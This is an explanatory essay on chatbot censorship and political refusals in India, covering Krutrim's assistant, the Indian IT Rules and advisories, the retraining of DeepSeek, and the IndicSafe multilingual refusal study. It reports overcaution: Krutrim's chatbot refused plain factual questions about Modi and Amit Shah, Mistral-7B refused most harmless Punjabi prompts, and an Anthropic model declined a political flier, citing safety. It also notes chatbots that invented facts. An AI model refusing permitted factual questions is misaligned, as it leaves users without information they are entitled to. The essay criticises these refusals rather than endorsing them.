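This difference probably explains why accounts of retraining disagree. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes several successful attempts by independent groups, who fine-tuned R1 on factual answers, or edited and compressed its weights, and got models that refused less while keeping most of their ability. It concludes that the censorship is neither "a thin detachable mask" nor a fixed essence of the model. The China Media Project, which judged what the models said when they did answer, was much less impressed.

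Perplexity, an American search company, made the best-known attempt. It released its retrained version, R1-1776, in mid-February 2025, after compiling a dataset on 300 topics that Chinese authorities censor. According to China Media Project's *Rehabilitating DeepSeek* (4 March 2025), the model handled most contentious subjects with more nuance than the original in English, but had barely changed in Chinese and still called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China". Another Californian company, Bespoke Labs, trained a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's output. The China Media Project reported that this model advised users to respect differing perspectives on Taiwan and then told them that the island was Chinese territory.

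Many hosts don't try to retrain the model. Nvidia offered R1 to businesses with no sign of retraining, and said that adapting it was up to the developers who used it. Those developers may be reluctant to retrain it because of the added expense. KrASIA's *Indian companies look to Chinese LLMs as AI costs bite* reports that Indian firms increasingly use Chinese models to contain their spending.

A model adapted from a Chinese one can keep its original slant and gain another. Wang (2026), in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, describes a Ugandan chatbot, fine-tuned from Qwen3, that repeats Beijing's preferred account of China and also softens criticism of Uganda's government. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville and colleagues tested models from ten companies, including some built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of Chinese guidance, though a single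 slanted answer was enough to fail that standard.

Against this record, Krutrim's version looks surprisingly free of censorship. Krutrim put its full R1 online about three weeks after DeepSeek released the model. To remove the censorship in that time, it would have had to do better than Perplexity, which had hired experts for the purpose. More likely, the February test asked mainly about well-known sensitive subjects, where dropping the app's filter and adding a few instructions would make the most difference. The China Media Project later found bias that such questions can miss. When asked about natural disasters in China, R1 treated official figures as infallible and described the government's response as effective and humane. No one has published a result for Krutrim's version on a question like that, or on any question identified as having been asked in Hindi.

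## Did Indian rules require the restrictions, and whose values does a national model follow?

India's rules give little support to the idea that Krutrim avoided politics because the government required it to, although the timing suggests a connection. Krutrim opened its chatbot to the public days after an Indian minister accused Google of breaking the law with an answer about Narendra Modi. The IT ministry then issued an advisory on AI and elections.

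### The Gemini affair

In February 2024 an X user posted a chat in which Google's Gemini said that some experts had described Modi's policies as fascist. Nover's *A warning from India* reports that the reasons Gemini gave included the ruling party's Hindu nationalism and "its use of violence against religious minorities". Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then a junior IT minister from that party, replied that Gemini's statements were "direct violations of Rule 3(1)(b)" of India's IT Rules and broke several provisions of the criminal code.

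Waghre (2025) points out in *X in India* that the minister never specified how the answer broke the rule. Chandrasekhar had made a similar accusation in November 2023, when Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, called the pro-government website OpIndia biased and unreliable. Business Standard reported that the ministry sent Google a notice after the Gemini answer and that Google promptly apologised.

Rule 3(1)(b) lists the kinds of material that intermediaries should keep users from sharing. Intermediaries are services that carry other people's content, and Indian law limits their liability for it, a protection called safe harbour. Waghre, who then ran the Internet Freedom Foundation, told Scroll that the rules "don't say anything about bias". Nikhil Narendran, a technology lawyer, objected that the rule covers third-party information, whereas a chatbot learns from many people's opinions and composes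 its own reply. Nikhil Pahwa, who founded the technology policy site Medianama, added that a chat stays private until someone posts a screenshot of it.

Narendran's argument is persuasive, but it has a drawback for AI companies. If a chatbot's answer isn't third-party content, the company may escape the rule but also lose safe harbour. It could then be liable for a false statement much as a newspaper would be. Krutrim's chatbot had invented cricket results, so the company had an obvious reason to keep it from answering a question about criminal charges against the home minister, whatever the IT ministry wanted.

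### The advisories of March 2024

The first advisory came at the start of March, with a general election approaching. According to the Internet Governance Project, a research group, it required companies to get explicit government permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. They also had to label such models as fallible, warn users through a consent pop-up, and attach metadata to AI-generated content so that others could trace it. Their systems could not permit "any bias or discrimination" or threaten the integrity of the election. The ministry wanted a report on compliance within 15 days.

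The text applied to platforms of any size, though Chandrasekhar said it was aimed mainly at "significant platforms" and that start-ups didn't need to ask permission. Krutrim was probably exempt from the permission requirement on the minister's reading but not on the text alone, because the word "unreliable" in the text described its chatbot well in its launch week.

After widespread criticism, the ministry issued a revised advisory that dropped the permission requirement and changed some other provisions, according to Waghre. The revision kept both the clause on bias and elections and the demand for labels.

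Neither version had the force of law. The legal site Mondaq says the ministry's advisories on generative AI lacked statutory force and the authorities didn't enforce them thoroughly. Platforms could contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence, according to ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour*.

The advisory contained no instruction to avoid politics, even for a company that treated it as binding. Taken literally, its bias clause would forbid a chatbot from shielding Modi while criticising his rivals. A chatbot can easily satisfy such a clause by refusing questions about both sides, and Krutrim's reportedly avoided both Modi and Rahul Gandhi. This behaviour fits the advisory fairly well, but the report comes from the chatbot's first weeks and may describe a filter Krutrim installed before the advisory existed.

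### The rules in 2026

India has since adopted binding rules on AI-generated content, but they mainly concern deepfakes. The amended IT Rules, in force since 20 February 2026, require intermediaries to label permitted AI content and take technical measures against unlawful content. Intermediaries that fail to comply lose safe harbour. Singh (2026), in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, describes the rules as covering audio, visual or audio-visual content that AI has made or altered to look real. A written answer about a politician seems to fall outside that definition.

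The government still hasn't settled whether a chatbot is an intermediary. When a member of parliament asked, the junior IT minister Jitin Prasada replied on 29 July 2026 that it depends on the nature of the service and the functions it performs, according to *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026). The member also asked whether the government would issue guidelines to separate AI systems that retrieve other people's content from those that write their own, but Prasada announced none in his reply. Krutrim's chatbot fell into both groups, since it searched the web and then composed an answer.

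Advisories may soon carry more weight, because on 30 March 2026 the ministry published a draft rule that would tie safe harbour to compliance with its directions. In May the Global Network Initiative's *GNI Raises Concerns Over India's Draft IT Amendment Rules 2026* (2026) warned that this could expand "untransparent government influence" over platforms' moderation decisions. The rule was still a proposal in August, when an official said the ministry might bring it in separately from the rest of the draft, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). The ministry was still using advisories in December, when it called on platforms to show affected users the government's takedown notices, except blocking orders under Section 69A of the IT Act, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026).

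If the draft becomes law, a company could lose its legal protection because of a clause like the one on bias, at least if its chatbot counts as an intermediary. Krutrim never faced that risk with its first chatbot, which it had replaced in June 2025.

### Grok and the cautious assistants

Other assistants operated under the same rules with very different results. Business Standard reports that ChatGPT and Gemini completely avoid religion and politics in India, but it cites no test, so this may be overstated. It attributes the avoidance to two embarrassing incidents. In the first, ChatGPT joked about one religion's god but avoided figures from other faiths. The second was Gemini's answer about Modi.

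By contrast, when a satirical account asked Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform X, in March 2025 whether Modi or Rahul Gandhi was more honest, Grok chose Gandhi. Kapoor (2025), in *Unfiltered with Grok*, questioned Grok further for the German broadcaster DW, and it named Modi's party and its allies as the greatest threat to Indian democracy. Grok was also unreliable. It ranked India 159th for press freedom in one answer and 150th in another, and said that communal violence had fallen since 2017, although DW found that it had risen.

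The government's response was milder than its response to Google. Unnamed officials spoke of "informal discussions" with X and stressed that they had sent no formal notice. They presented the problem as Grok's abusive Hindi, not its politics. But The Times of India reported that users who provoked "inflammatory" answers might face criminal action. Business Standard described the ministry as investigating Grok and quoted an official who cited the government's powers under Sections 69 and 79 of the IT Act.

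Waghre links the change in tone to Musk's closeness to the Trump administration and his business interests in India. This is conjecture, but it would help explain why companies under the same rules took different risks. Krutrim had no foreign government backing it, and its founder's other businesses depended on India.

### Did the advisory cause Krutrim's refusals?

No public source shows a government order telling Krutrim to restrict political answers. Krutrim could have received one and been unable to say so, since X said in February 2024 that Indian law prevented it from publishing the orders it received. However, X was describing takedown orders, and a takedown order would be an odd explanation for a chatbot's ongoing refusal to discuss a politician in private chats.

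The best evidence against a legal requirement is the China Media Project's test, in which Yotta's assistant criticised Modi and Krutrim's own V2 model criticised India's record on press freedom. A general legal duty to refuse would have applied to both Indian models.

India's IT Rules and the March advisories contain nothing comparable to the requirements reported in China. Staunstrup (2026), in *Kinesisk censur läcker in i amerikansk AI*, cites a 2024 Axios report that Chinese authorities make AI companies prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their models must refuse, and 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether the models' answers are "safe".

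The advisory may still have contributed by making companies nervous. Waghre told Scroll that statements like Chandrasekhar's would leave intermediaries operating "under ambiguity", and Narendran predicted a "huge deterrent impact". The election can't fully explain the restrictions, because the chatbot was still refusing political questions in January 2025, more than seven months after the vote. No version of the advisory explains why the chatbot responded to a question about burning scooters by referring the user to the manufacturer's website.

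Krutrim may have restricted its assistant out of fear of a minister, to protect its business or to comply with the law, but users could not tell which. The apology doesn't help distinguish these motives if Krutrim would have written the same one in each case. Dated internal instructions could settle the matter, as could a record of the same questions asked before and after the advisory, but Krutrim has published neither.

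The same difficulty arises in much larger tests. Newsday's *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports a study by the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The board sent ten commercial models seven kinds of request for political criticism, in English and as a user in Australia. The models were much more likely to criticise the authorities in places such as Japan and Britain than in countries that punish criticism, such as Thailand and Saudi Arabia. The board couldn't determine why, but suggested that the models had absorbed a bias from their training data or that the companies had weighed the legal risks.

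### What "Indian ethos" meant

Aggarwal wanted Krutrim to seem Indian in both its caution and its confidence. At the launch, he promised that the chatbot would keep "the aesthetic sense and sensibilities of the Indian ethos". He demonstrated this with its answer that India was a country before British rule, which contradicted ChatGPT's answer.

The historian Aditya Mukherjee told Scroll that this was wrong because the states of the time didn't match the extent of what is now India, though the Mauryan and Mughal empires came close. Part of the disagreement is over whether "country" means a shared civilisation, in which case yes is a reasonable answer, or one state with one government, in which case the answer should be no. Mukherjee taught at a university in Delhi, and Aggarwal had presented one side of an argument among Indians, rather than between India and the West, as the national view.

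There is still a good case for a national model. Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Indian AI company Sarvam, argues that dependence on foreign models could make India a digital colony, and wants AI that works by voice and in Indian languages, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Foreign models are also political, as the Oversight Board's results show, though people who call Indian models political sometimes write as if only the Indian ones were. In August, Hindustan Times' *Chinese censorship is leaking into answers from American AI* (2026) reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini could respond to sensitive questions the way China's censored chatbots do. In one test, an Anthropic model declined to make a flier criticising Xi Jinping, citing safety.

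This could have happened without anyone intending it. A study in *Nature* found that ChatGPT, asked in English whether China is a democracy, said that it generally isn't considered one, but answered in Chinese that "it depends on how you define 'democracy'". The researchers attribute such differences to training text that governments have shaped, and found no evidence that governments had deliberately targeted the chatbots. A model might also pick up censorship by being trained on another model's answers. Staunstrup reports that the American laboratory CTGT tested this by training a model on the answers of a censored DeepSeek model, and found that the censorship didn't always carry over fully.

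These results support the complaint about foreign models more than the remedy. An Indian model trained on the same web pages, or on a foreign model's output, can inherit the same tendencies. Krutrim's first chatbot called itself OpenAI's creation because of a dataset Krutrim had used for fine-tuning.

A more serious objection is that "local values" can come to mean the government's values or the owner's. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, describes sovereign AI as an extension of the Modi government's doctrine of self-reliance, and argues that India's approach to regulation also allows greater state control over AI development. According to Scroll, Rest of World found that some Indian chatbots that imitate Hindu deities praised Modi, criticised his opponents and at times condoned violence.

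Supporters of national models can argue that every model has an owner, and that Indians have more influence over an owner in Bengaluru than over one in San Francisco or Hangzhou. Krutrim's chatbot also criticised Aggarwal's conduct in the quarrel with Kunal Kamra, so it didn't simply repeat its owner's views. But Krutrim's users had no list of restricted topics, and people can't object to restrictions they don't know about, so an Indian owner who won't say what the model avoids is not much more accountable than a foreign one.

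### When silence is sensible

There is also a case for chatbots saying less about politics in a country where a rumour can start a riot. Pranesh Prakash told Scroll that anyone who asks a chatbot whether a politician is a fascist expects it to agree with their moral compass, which it can't do for everyone. Grok's errors about communal violence are another reason for caution. A chatbot that confidently tells millions of people something false about such violence could do real harm, and declining to answer at least avoids this.

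But Krutrim refused much more than this argument can justify. It can justify declining to say whether Modi is a fascist, but not declining to say who he is, as Krutrim's DeepSeek did, or which charges a court cleared Amit Shah of. Those are matters of record that a chatbot with web search can cite. Refusing to answer also isn't neutral between the parties, because questions about how the country is run are mostly about the party in power.

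Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation told Kapoor that "India is a very censorial society" and that people who are afraid to say things feel safer asking a chatbot. Refusals do the most harm to users who have nobody else to ask. A sensible policy would be to withhold verdicts, supply sourced facts and tell users whether their question called for a verdict or for facts.

### Different refusals in different languages

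Whatever policy a company chooses, its model may apply it unevenly. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026), in *IndicSafe*, wrote 500 prompts on subjects such as caste, religion and politics, had native speakers translate them into 12 South Asian languages, and gave them to ten models. Krutrim's was not among them. GPT-4o sorted the 60,000 replies into four categories. Results for six of the models, in per cent, were as follows:

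| Model | Safe | Unsafe | Refusal | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-3 | 83.7 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 3.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 2.6 | 27.1 | 10.0 |
| Cohere Command A | 59.2 | 12.9 | 8.8 | 19.1 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 58.5 | 20.7 | 16.1 | 4.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 12.9 | 45.5 | 35.3 | 6.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 | 4.6 | 49.5 | 16.0 | 30.0 |

Mistral-7B refused most often but still gave unsafe answers to nearly half the prompts, so a high refusal rate doesn't show that a model refuses the right things. In Punjabi it refused 61.6% of the harmless control questions, the highest rate in the study. Across all models, Odia, Kannada and Punjabi drew more refusals and unclear replies than Hindi and Marathi. The Punjabi refusals probably happened because developers had less Punjabi text and fewer Punjabi safety examples to train on, not because anyone decided to give Punjabi speakers fewer answers.

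In the study, a model's replies fell into the same category in all 12 languages for only 12.8% of prompts. This figure overstates the inconsistency, because one odd reply out of 12 counts as a failure. If each translation had an independent 84% chance of getting the model's usual kind of reply, all 12 would match only about 12% of the time ($0.84^{12} \approx 0.12$). The categories also overlap, since the instructions allowed an appropriate refusal to count as "safe". The political prompts included misinformation and incitement, which a model often should refuse, so the high refusal rates on those prompts don't show that models avoid ordinary political questions.

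The differences between languages are still large enough to matter for Krutrim. The company promoted its chatbot's command of Indian languages, but the published exchanges on politics and Ola are in English. Users writing in Tamil or Punjabi may have met more or fewer refusals.

### The argument over Sarvam

India's latest dispute about sovereign AI was about where models come from and had little to do with the content of their answers. In November 2026 Sarvam, which had trained its own 105-billion-parameter model with subsidised computing power from the government's IndiaAI Mission, began selling access to models from DeepSeek and other Chinese developers. Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026) reports that Sarvam was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day on a DeepSeek model. Critics asked why a company that had campaigned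 for India's independence in AI was reselling Chinese technology.

Sarvam's founders replied that private investors had paid for the new service's chips, that the income would help fund Indian models, and that users' data would stay in India. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, defended them on 25 November. According to webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026), he saw no misuse of public support, said that AI companies need revenue, and added that government departments also use open-weight models because the data "does not leak out of the country".

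Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan accept in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that a company with public support must answer for what it promised to build, but they blame the government more for backing chosen champions without building an industry around them. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that the government may ask sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign companies' most advanced systems.

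Aggarwal had made the same argument about data when Krutrim began hosting DeepSeek in 2025, and it also did not address the answers that models give Indian users. Neither Krishnan nor Sarvam's founders offered any test of those answers.
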